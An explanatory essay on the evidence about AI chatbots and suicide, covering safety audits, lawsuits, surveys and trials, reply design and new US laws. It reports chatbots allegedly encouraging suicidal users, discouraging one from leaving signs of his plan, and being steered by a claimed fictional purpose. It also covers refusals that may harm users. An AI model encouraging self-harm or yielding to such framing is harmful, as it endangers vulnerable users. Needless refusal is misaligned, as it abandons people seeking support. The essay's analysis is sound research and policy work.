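A simulated user can write like a person in crisis without behaving like one. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians judged only 1% of the exchanges they rated to be clearly artificial. But real people hesitate, go quiet for a day or come back at night in a different mood. The simulated user in the September audit had no age or history and refused help in the same words every time. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians, but no teenagers, checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic.

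Automated grading adds more uncertainty, partly because human experts don't fully agree about what a concerning reply is. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two human raters' scores for the same reply had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The grading model's correlation with a human rater was slightly higher, at 0.49. Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve their definitions of harmful behaviour, but that didn't test how accurately the grading model applied them. Their grader was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

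Most of these researchers reached the chatbots through programming interfaces, which give developers direct access to a model. That leaves out much of the consumer product, including the company's hidden instructions, its classifiers and any memory of earlier chats. Some of these would make the product safer than the model alone, but a memory full of despairing conversations might make it less safe. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing public products. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) did the same, using 1,674 simulated dialogues with the Replika app.

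The models also change too quickly for any result to last. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions were generally less concerning than older ones, except for Grok. Nepal and colleagues found that the newer version persisted less with referrals in all five pairs they compared, and about half as much in OpenAI's two pairs. Both findings could be true, because a newer model can give fewer harmful replies and also drop a referral sooner.

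A chatbot's disposition to repeat a referral is different from its disposition to avoid harmful advice, so a single ranking of "safe" chatbots would be misleading. The Claude models persisted least with referrals in the September audit, but Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest harmful conversations in the crisis test. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted most, while its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest failure rate in *SAFE-Teen*.

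These limits make the exact percentages doubtful. They are less likely to explain the differences between models, since most of the flaws apply to every chatbot in a test. Only a large bias toward particular companies could turn 10% into 92.5%, and the fixed scripts also produced wide gaps between models.

### What can the misuse defence explain?

The misuse defence is strongest when the harmful reply is rare and the user needed skill to get it. Suppose someone tries dozens of specialised techniques over several days before one gets past the safeguards, and most other chatbots fail under the same attack. The reply would show that the safeguards can fail, but it would be weak evidence of how the model responds to people who write to it in distress.

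The defence that the user manipulated the model explains much less when the pressure is mild and predictable. Declining a hotline takes no skill, and suicidal people often refuse help. Teenagers argue with limits, and lonely people talk for a long time. If a model's replies become dangerous under these conditions, the company can't treat the conditions as an attack, because its product should be able to handle them.

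Adam Raine's statement that he was building a character falls somewhere between these cases. He may have meant to deceive ChatGPT, unlike someone who simply refuses help, but he needed no skill to repeat a reason ChatGPT had suggested. Zane Shamblin allegedly disguised nothing. If so, his messages explain why the conversation was about suicide, but not why ChatGPT encouraged him.

The tests described here show that a better reply to the same message was possible, but they mostly measured what happened to simulated people in danger or distress, not how much help other users lost. OpenAI could therefore object that comparing a chatbot with the safest model in a test is unfair, because that model might be safe only by refusing too much. Still, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are general assistants that people use for all sorts of work, so they can't be refusing everything.

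### What do the deaths show about the models?

A transcript of a conversation that preceded a death can show that a model gave a harmful reply, but not how often it does so. NPR calculates that about 1.35 million people a week may discuss suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT. If only one in 100,000 of them got a seriously harmful reply, that would be 13 or 14 people a week, or about 700 a year. Even a failure rate that low could lead to many lawsuits, so the number of lawsuits is poor evidence of a general tendency.

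Repeated failures in one person's conversations are better evidence. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is seriously harmful, at random, and someone receives 10,000 replies. The chance of five or more harmful ones is less than one in ten million, so we wouldn't expect to find even one such person among a million equally heavy users. If the Raines' quotations are accurate, Adam received at least five, so chance is a poor explanation and something about his conversations must have made harmful replies much more likely.

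That something could include his own messages, the length of the exchange, the memory feature and ChatGPT's earlier replies. These are all conditions under which the model responded, and OpenAI could have expected most of them in a product that suicidal people use every week. This and the differences between models in the tests make it reasonable to treat the deaths as a sign of a weakness in some models, and not only of what some users asked for.

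The inference does not prove that a model caused a death, because a model can have a dangerous disposition, and show it to someone, without changing what that person does. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which discusses Sewell's case, states that accounts of such cases do not establish causation. It describes how risk could build up over a long conversation, but does not claim that this happened in the reported cases.

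Tests of 2026 models also don't show how the earlier ones behaved. Of the simulations described here, only the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues included GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and it did so without ChatGPT's memory. None included the Character.AI model that Sewell talked to in February 2024. Character.AI's poor results in 2026 make the allegations about his conversations more plausible, but those results come from a different model.

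OpenAI could get much closer to an answer about Adam if it still has the version of the model he used. It could take his transcript up to the moment before a harmful reply, have the model answer 1,000 times, then remove his statement about a character and repeat the test. Suppose the model gave the dangerous information 900 times with the statement. If it also did so 850 times without it, the statement would explain very little. If it did so only three times without it, OpenAI would have good evidence that the statement made the difference in that exchange. It would still be fair to ask how easily a single sentence should change the model's reply.

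## How can anyone tell whether the chatbot changed the outcome?

Rerunning Adam Raine's conversations could show how ChatGPT tends to behave, but not whether he would have lived if its replies had been safer. Saying that ChatGPT's behaviour contributed to his death goes further than describing that behaviour, and saying that chatbots raise the number of suicides is a much broader claim.

A dangerous reply may not affect what the user does, and even proof that chatbots contributed to some deaths wouldn't show that they increase the total number of suicides. Suppose a chatbot causes 300 suicides in a year and prevents 500 others. There are 200 fewer suicides than there would have been without it, but the families of the 300 people who died still have a legitimate complaint.

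Chatbots could also increase the number of deaths without anyone being able to tell which deaths they caused. If 100 people would have died without chatbots and 120 died with them, chatbots caused at least 20 of those deaths. The chance that a chatbot made the difference in a randomly chosen death is therefore at least one in six. The chance could be higher, because chatbots may have, for example, caused 50 deaths and prevented 30. To say more about a particular death, we would need to know what happened in that person's conversations.

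### How many users would die anyway?

About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*. The rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If a chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users and their annual suicide rate was 9 per 100,000, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or more than 2,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect.

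The rate of 8.9 is age-standardised, which means statisticians adjusted it so that populations with different age mixes can be compared. The adjustment matters little here, since dividing 727,000 deaths by a world population of about 7.9 billion gives 9.2 per 100,000. The number of users matters more. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT in February 2026 was 900 million, which would give 81,000 deaths. Adding up several companies' users could easily produce a total above 1.2 billion, but would count people who use two chatbots twice.

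Users also differ from the world's population as a whole. In 2021, the suicide rate ranged from 6.6 per 100,000 people in South America to 11.1 in Europe, according to Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021*. At those rates, 1.2 billion people would have between 79,000 and 133,000 suicides a year. ChatGPT's users must be at least 13, which raises the expected number because younger children have the lowest suicide rate. People who turn to a chatbot because they are depressed would also raise it, while users in countries or age groups with low rates would reduce it.

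Even if chatbots were harmless, many thousands of bereaved families would therefore have a recent chat history to read. A few dozen lawsuits can't show that chatbots have raised the number of suicides. But the base rate doesn't refute any of those lawsuits, because a chatbot could still have caused a particular death.

National statistics wouldn't easily reveal a small effect. A 1% rise in suicides among 1.2 billion users would mean about 1,080 more deaths a year. The WHO's worldwide estimate of suicides rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US suicide rate rose 37% from 2000 to 2018. Because other causes change the numbers this much, a rise or fall since 2022 would be weak evidence about chatbots.

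### What a transcript can add

A timestamped transcript can show whether the person or the chatbot raised an idea first. If part of a plan first appeared in the chatbot's reply and the person later adopted it, the reply is a likely source. Adam's parents allege that this happened before his first attempt.

A transcript can also suggest what the person didn't know. Someone who asks a question probably lacks the answer or wants to confirm it, but might have found it elsewhere an hour later. The person's browsing history could show whether they had already looked for it. Because a crisis can be short, an hour's delay might have mattered even if the information was easy to find.

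The strongest evidence may come from cases where the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, because the transcript can show what else the person was considering doing. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan for someone to find, and ChatGPT asked him not to. If investigators confirmed that he had intended to do this and then left nothing out, the reply probably changed what he did. Even so, a relative might not have seen the evidence in time, or he might not have accepted help.

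Sophie Rottenberg's case shows how much can remain uncertain even with a very long transcript. NPR reported that her parents had put her anxiety down to job hunting and only learned about "Harry" when her best friend looked at her laptop months after her death. The chats show that she told ChatGPT what she had hidden from everyone else, but they can't show whether she would have told her friend or nobody if she'd had no chatbot.

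For many young people, the transcript may be the only record that such conversations took place. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it.

Someone who reads a transcript knowing that the user died will look for the reply that caused the death. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point and that some users drift into a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If so, there may be no such reply to find. A fairer test would mix the transcripts of people who died with those of similar users who survived, and ask clinicians to rate the replies without knowing who had died. But even if the replies to those who died were worse, that may be because those users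 wrote darker messages.

OpenAI's point that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT has the same limitation, since it doesn't show what he would have done without the chatbot. Courts can still decide such cases because the law doesn't require certainty about what would otherwise have happened.

### Studies of patients and users

The largest search of medical records so far comes from Denmark. Researchers at Aarhus University looked for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, PsyPost reported. They found 181 mentions in more than ten million notes, according to Futurism. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems.

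Thirty-eight patients are about 0.07% of the total, but that isn't the rate of harm. The search could find a case only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and staff wrote it down, and it would have missed a note that named only Character.AI. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", though the researchers say they haven't shown a causal link. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

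Other researchers have studied people already thought to have been harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 online reports from such people and those close to them, and found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 55.1%. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases from news reports, in which adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes, but journalists may be more likely to report a teenager's death than an adult's. These collections help describe the harm, but they can't show how common it is because they include no unharmed users.

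Surveys include both, but they have trouble separating cause from effect. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 20,000 people. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Could daily AI chatbot use be linked to higher depression symptoms?* (2026). As in the Jed Foundation's survey, the distress may have come before the chatbot use.

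In a survey of 18- to 24-year-olds reported by HealthDay, people who had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past month were 2.2 times as likely to have significant symptoms of depression as those who hadn't. We would expect something close to this even if chatbots were harmless, just as people who took a painkiller last month had more headaches than people who didn't. The chatbot users were also 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have asked family, which counts against the idea that chatbots generally replace other people, although they could for some users.

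*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for programming, and the link with programming was a little stronger (0.057 versus 0.039 on the same scale). Few people would conclude that using AI for programming causes depression, so the link with companionship is also weak evidence of harm.

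Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for support, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Respondents with suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to those without, but more reliance on the chatbot, more destabilising experiences and more harmful chatbot behaviour. Of those who had actively thought of killing themselves, 66.7% reported that the chatbot had normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 44.1% of those who had not.

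How often people used chatbots for support wasn't clearly related to how much of this behaviour they reported, so heavier use alone doesn't explain the difference. Suicidal users may raise subjects on which a bad reply is more likely, or remember bad replies better. The replies may also have made some of them more suicidal. The survey asked everything at one time and relied on memories of the past year, so it can't separate these explanations.

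*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% said a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts and 14.7% said one had encouraged self-harm. The researchers had only the teenagers' accounts of what the chatbots wrote. A teenager might count a sympathetic reply as encouragement, and some teenagers give joke answers to surveys.

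A chatbot that seems cold can also do harm. In a Nigerian clinic, 3 of 12 patients with AI-related stress said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or invalidate them, according to *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*. Three patients are too few to establish a rate, but their reports are a reason not to assume that every refusal is safe.

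None of these studies followed users over time to see whose suicidal thoughts got worse. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on young people and found no study that had done so.

### Evidence that chatbots help

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence of benefit. The researchers surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3%, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues describe the same finding as 3% saying that an AI companion had prevented a suicide attempt, which is a stronger claim because suicidal thoughts often pass without an attempt. Such thoughts can also pass without a chatbot, so these students' thoughts might have stopped without Replika.

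The survey had no comparison group, and students who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it. It also couldn't include users who had died, whereas the lawsuits can't include anyone a chatbot saved. Still, 30 people's accounts of their own crises are some evidence, and dismissing them while accepting users' reports of harm would be inconsistent.

Varadarajan and colleagues also found some signs of benefit. Among the 98 participants who answered the relevant question, those whose chatbot more often helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to say they had delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges (a moderate correlation of 0.39). This may not be an effect of the chatbot, because people who can organise their thoughts may also be better at waiting.

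A randomised trial deals with this problem by using chance to decide who gets the chatbot. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, clearly more than in the waiting-list group.

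The Therabot trial compared users with people on a waiting list, who knew they were getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from expectation or attention. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, unlike in most people's use of ChatGPT. Varadarajan and colleagues note that such trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. The result shows that a purpose-built chatbot can relieve depression, but it provides little evidence of how a general assistant affects someone in a suicidal crisis.

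Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 Americans with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used another therapy chatbot. Symptoms fell considerably within 10 weeks, although 57.2% of the participants were in a group that didn't respond. There was no control group, and people who join a study when they feel bad often improve anyway. The paper lists Slingshot AI, which develops such chatbots, among its authors' affiliations.

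### Do words change whether people die?

Decades of research on news coverage of suicide provide the closest evidence on whether words can affect how many people die. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of reporting on celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the reports. When the reports named a method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%.

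Coverage can protect people too. In a 2010 study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler's team found that suicides tended to fall after stories about people who had got through a suicidal crisis without attempting suicide. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to die until three boys remind him of another way out. In 2021, the team studied a song by the American rapper Logic about a caller who gets help from a crisis line. When the song was getting the most attention, the crisis line received almost 10,000 more calls than expected, and there were about 245 fewer suicides, though with wide uncertainty.

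Most of these studies compare dates, so other events at the same time could explain part of the change. But the harmful and protective findings together make it unlikely that words have no effect on someone already at risk. They also suggest that it matters whether a reply describes a way to die or a way to get through a crisis.

The size of any effect a chatbot's words would have is harder to estimate. A news report reaches millions of people on one day, so researchers can look for its effect in death statistics, but a chatbot writes something different for each user. Its reply might have more influence than an article because it responds to one person's own reasons, or less because it lacks a celebrity's example.

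### What would settle it?

To learn whether chatbots raise the number of suicides, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots or none. Suicide is rare, so the groups would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise from 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow roughly 4.8 million people in each of two groups for a year.

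Only a large chatbot company could run a comparison of that size, and it may already have the data. If it randomly chose which users got a new version first, independent researchers could link the accounts to official death records, under strict privacy rules, and compare the two groups. A difference in suicides would show that a chatbot's behaviour affects how many people die. Companies could start by releasing when each group received each version and how they chose the groups.

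That comparison wouldn't show whether either version was better or worse than no chatbot. To find out, researchers could recruit chatbot users who had recently been in hospital for a suicidal crisis and randomly offer half of them help to stop using chatbots. Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths in such a group. If 5.3% of those who carried on showed suicidal behaviour within six months, as in Stanley's emergency department study, detecting a 20% relative difference would take about 7,700 people in each group. If only half of those offered help stopped, the trial would need about four times as many people.

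Smaller studies could start sooner. Zuromski and colleagues propose surveying high-risk adolescents several times a day and, if they agree, collecting their chatbot transcripts. Researchers have already used similar methods to study other technology. *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk* compared screenshots from people's phones at night with their suicidal thoughts the next day, and *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth* describes an app trial with suicidal thoughts as its main outcome. Comparing transcripts with survey answers could show whether a person's suicidal thoughts tend to rise or fall in the hours after particular kinds of reply, but such a study would be too small to measure an effect on deaths.

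## What should a chatbot do when a user refuses help or gives a false reason?

Studies large enough to show which replies save lives would take years, but companies have to decide now how their chatbots respond. The mildest option is to leave one dangerous detail out of a reply, and the most drastic is to send the police to someone's home. Mistakes do far more damage when the response is drastic, so a company should require much stronger evidence of danger before choosing one.

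### Withholding the detail, whatever the reason

A chatbot doesn't have to work out whether a user is lying if the truth wouldn't change its answer. If it leaves the practical details out of every story about suicide, someone who falsely claims to be a novelist gets the same help as a real one, and the lie doesn't get them those details.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a general version of this idea, called "safe completions". Earlier training had taught models to comply with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. The newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 after Adam Raine had died, penalises dangerous content in the reply, whatever the user seems to intend. In the company's tests, it made models safer on requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and the remaining mistakes were less severe. Those tests weren't mainly about suicide, so they are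 indirect evidence here.

In its May 2026 account of ChatGPT's safeguards, OpenAI states a rule against giving instructions for suicide and mentions no exception for fiction. Washington's new chatbot law similarly requires reasonable measures against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Test results from Anthropic suggest that a chatbot can protect people in danger without turning away most writers, who may object that cautious chatbots refuse far more than the dangerous detail. The company reported in December 2025 that its newest Claude models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on the subject. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and a reply that isn't a refusal can still be too timid to help a novelist.

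However, a chatbot that withholds details can still encourage self-harm. For example, ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival, a statement that contains no dangerous information.

### Staying in the conversation and offering help again

If a user turns down a crisis line because the last call went badly, a chatbot could ask what went wrong, suggest a text service, and ask whether a friend is awake. It could also help with parts of a safety plan, such as choosing whom to contact first. Repeating the number would ignore what the user wrote, but the chatbot shouldn't treat one refusal as final, so it could return to the subject later in different words.

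The September 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots differ enormously in how long they keep recommending help, but it didn't test which approach makes users more likely to accept help. Anthropic's results for whole conversations also measure the quality of the replies rather than their effect on users. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these conversations, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, which came out earlier the same year. Both scores are well below the 99% for single messages.

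The number of referrals a chatbot makes is a poor guide to its safety, though companies have reasons to count them. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google over his suicide, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). As in Adam's case, the referral and the alleged encouragement could both have happened.

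Some adults want to talk about death without being treated as an emergency, including people who have wanted to die for years. A chatbot that keeps talking with them serves them better than most of the alternatives. It can ask once, plainly, whether they are in danger now, and then listen. It should still decline to help with a suicide plan, because that refusal harms them much less than losing the conversation would.

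### Carrying a disclosure forward

If someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks for help with a story on Friday, the Monday message should affect the Friday reply. For example, if 1% of the people who ask a certain question and say it is for a story were in danger, and they were 50 times as likely as the others to have disclosed suicidal thoughts earlier, about a third of the people in this group who had disclosed such thoughts would be in danger.

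A company could store a short safety note and leave the rest of the conversation out of the chatbot's memory. A provision of California's SB 1119 allows this but doesn't require it. The provision turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier chats by default for children, but doesn't count information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" as memory (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, in September 2026.

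The privacy objection is serious because the note would record one of the most sensitive facts about a person. The note could also become outdated. A student who had a terrible week in March shouldn't find in November that the chatbot won't discuss *Hamlet* normally. The company could let the note expire, show it to the user and bar its use for advertising. It is hard to decide how long the note should last, since suicidal thoughts can fade within hours and return months later.

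### Handing over to a more careful model

In 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. If the system switches models by mistake, the user gets a slower or stiffer reply, but nobody else learns what they wrote. A company can therefore use a sensitive detector and accept many false alarms.

Switching models can still be unpleasant for the user. Users complained that autumn about ChatGPT doing so without telling them, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks may notice that it suddenly sounds unfamiliar. OpenAI could reduce the shock by announcing the switch, or by making the usual model careful enough that no switch is needed.

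The usual model seems to have improved, at least on OpenAI's own tests, but Common Sense Media later found many crisis conversations in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no source of help.

### Ending the conversation

The Raines have asked the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide. OpenAI's published rules call for the opposite, and Anthropic takes a similar view. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models end a chat with a persistently abusive user, but it tells them not to do so when someone may be in danger.

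A chatbot can usually stop the dangerous part of a conversation and keep talking. In a role-play, for example, it can drop the story and speak plainly to the user. Ending the chat stops the conversation from getting worse, but it also leaves the person alone and probably feeling dismissed, possibly at the worst moment.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and it limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime. They could still make stories and videos with the characters. Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert help. Months later, in early 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

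A ban on under-18s doesn't depend on recognising a crisis, so it could have protected Sewell Setzer even on the night when nothing he wrote mentioned death. But the company has to know who is under 18, and some teenagers will give a false age or move to an app with fewer safeguards. Others will lose something they found comforting. No published comparison shows whether the ban reduced self-harm.

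Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill, AB 1064, that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots. In his veto message, he supported its aim but objected to "such broad restrictions" on minors' use of conversational AI. Adam's Law instead limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. By March 2025, Adam was allegedly spending well over two hours a day on ChatGPT. The time limit has no exception for a child whose hour runs out during a crisis, so companies will have to plan for that themselves.

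### The false-alarm problem

Fairly frequent mistakes are acceptable if a chatbot responds only within the conversation, but less so if it alerts someone else, because an alert reveals what the user wrote about.

Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million, are at risk. OpenAI estimated that share for conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that catches 90% of at-risk users finds about 1.6 million and misses 180,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags about 12 million people who are not at risk, so only about one in eight flagged people is at risk.

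The table keeps the 90% fixed and changes the rate of false alarms.

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | People at risk who are flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flagged people who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 million | 12 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1.6 million | 120,000 | 93% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually misses more people who are in danger.

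Human review can remove many of the false alarms, but it takes a lot of labor. If each of the 13.6 million flagged conversations took five minutes to read, a company would need more than 32,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. OpenAI sends alerts only for accounts linked to a parent or trusted contact, which greatly reduces the work but leaves all other users without an alert.

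Even a perfect detector would mostly flag people who are not about to die. At the worldwide suicide rate, about 2,000 of the 1.2 billion users would die by suicide in a given week. If all of them were among the 1.8 million people at risk, the detector would still flag nearly 900 people for each death that week. The others may be in distress and need support, but a flag is a poor basis for sending police.

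### Alerting a parent or a trusted contact

OpenAI uses software to look for signs of self-harm in the chats of teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Reviewers then read the case, and if they see acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false and argues that this is better than staying silent.

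ChatGPT's parental alerts work only if the teenager has agreed to link the accounts. The teenager can also unlink them later (Axios, *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, 2025), although OpenAI then tells the parent. That notice may be a useful warning, but it doesn't explain what is wrong.

Age prediction covers teenagers whose parents haven't set up parental controls. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day they use it. Users classed as minors get a more restricted version of ChatGPT, and adults classed as minors by mistake can prove their age with a selfie. The system can apply these restrictions automatically, but OpenAI can't alert a parent whose contact details it doesn't have.

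OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact for adults in May 2026. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to tell the contact in a short message that self-harm came up and ask them to check in. The message includes no quotations from the chat.

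This design partly addresses the privacy objection because the user chooses the contact in advance, perhaps in a calmer week, and can remove them at any time. But this also means that a person in crisis can remove the contact. OpenAI's staff still read private messages, which some users will find worse than an alert to a friend.

OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour. Since a crisis can turn into an attempt within minutes, many alerts would come too late. They would be more useful for someone like Adam, who wrote about suicide for months. The company has published no figures on how many alerts it sends, how many are false or what happens afterwards.

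Alerting a parent can also endanger a child if that parent is causing the distress. Adam's Law therefore drops the duty to notify where notifying would risk serious harm to the child. A chatbot may not be able to tell whether that risk exists, especially if the child has never mentioned what happens at home.

### People who stop disclosing

Users who know that a chatbot may report them might stop telling it the truth, as some patients do with their therapists. In 2020, the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber studied 66 patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they feared the practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will.

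Alerting parents could stop many young people from telling anyone about their mental health, because many who ask a chatbot about it tell nobody else. Suppose 100 teenagers would confide in a chatbot that never sends alerts, but only 70 would confide in one that does. If the chatbot alerted a parent in 20 of those 70 cases, 20 teenagers might get help from a parent, and the 30 who stayed away would tell no one. Whether the alerts do more good than harm depends on what the chatbot would have told the 30 and how the parents react.

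Clear rules should reduce the loss. Before any crisis, a chatbot can explain that talking about sadness doesn't trigger an alert but a serious and immediate threat may, and say who would receive the alert. Adam's Law requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. Some children will respond by choosing their words more carefully, which is a reason to keep the threshold for alerts high. It is a weaker reason to have no alerts, because a teenager who confides only in the chatbot would then be left to deal with the problem alone.

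### Calling emergency services

In September 2025, OpenAI was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Sam Altman said that notifying the authorities "may be reasonable" in such cases, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*.

A chatbot company is badly placed to do this. It may not know the user's name or location, and it can't stay on the line and hear that someone has calmed down, as a crisis line can. The American 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its contacts lead to a call to emergency services.

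Unwanted intervention can cause serious harm. Police officers have shot people they were sent to help, and a police visit may end in a forced hospital stay. In 2025, Natalia Emanuel and colleagues studied such stays in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by comparing patients who happened to see doctors more or less inclined to hospitalise people. In cases where doctors might reasonably disagree, hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit, but a doubtful case flagged by software is more likely to be one where doctors might disagree.

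The best argument for calling emergency services is that sometimes nothing else can work in time. If a user writes that they have begun an attempt, the danger is already present, and most people would want a friend who received that message to call an ambulance. A company could limit emergency calls to such cases, ask for medical responders where they exist, and have a person confirm every call. This would leave many people without a rescue, including some who will die, but it would avoid sending police officers to thousands of homes because of a risk score.

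### What the law requires

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators must have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. The penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

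California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The definition of a companion chatbot probably covers ChatGPT. It includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else.

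Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, though Oregon's has a narrower definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law | Starts | What the company must do about suicide |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Try to detect suicidal thoughts; refer the user to a crisis service |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Prevent suicide content; refer the user; publish the protocol |
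| Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Detect suicidal thoughts; refer the user |
| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Detect suicidal thoughts; refer the user; prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm |
| California's Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 (main duties) | For children, refer the user; if a threat is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line |

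Mondaq's *Pacific Northwest leads on AI companion regulation* says the Oregon and Washington laws also require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation. But the Washington wording Mayer Brown quotes requires only a response that refers the user to help.

New York's law and California's SB 243 require chatbots to refer users to crisis services, but don't specify what to do after a user declines. A chatbot that repeatedly displayed the same hotline number might comply with the referral requirement. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many referrals they issued, so the repeated referrals would make the chatbot look diligent.

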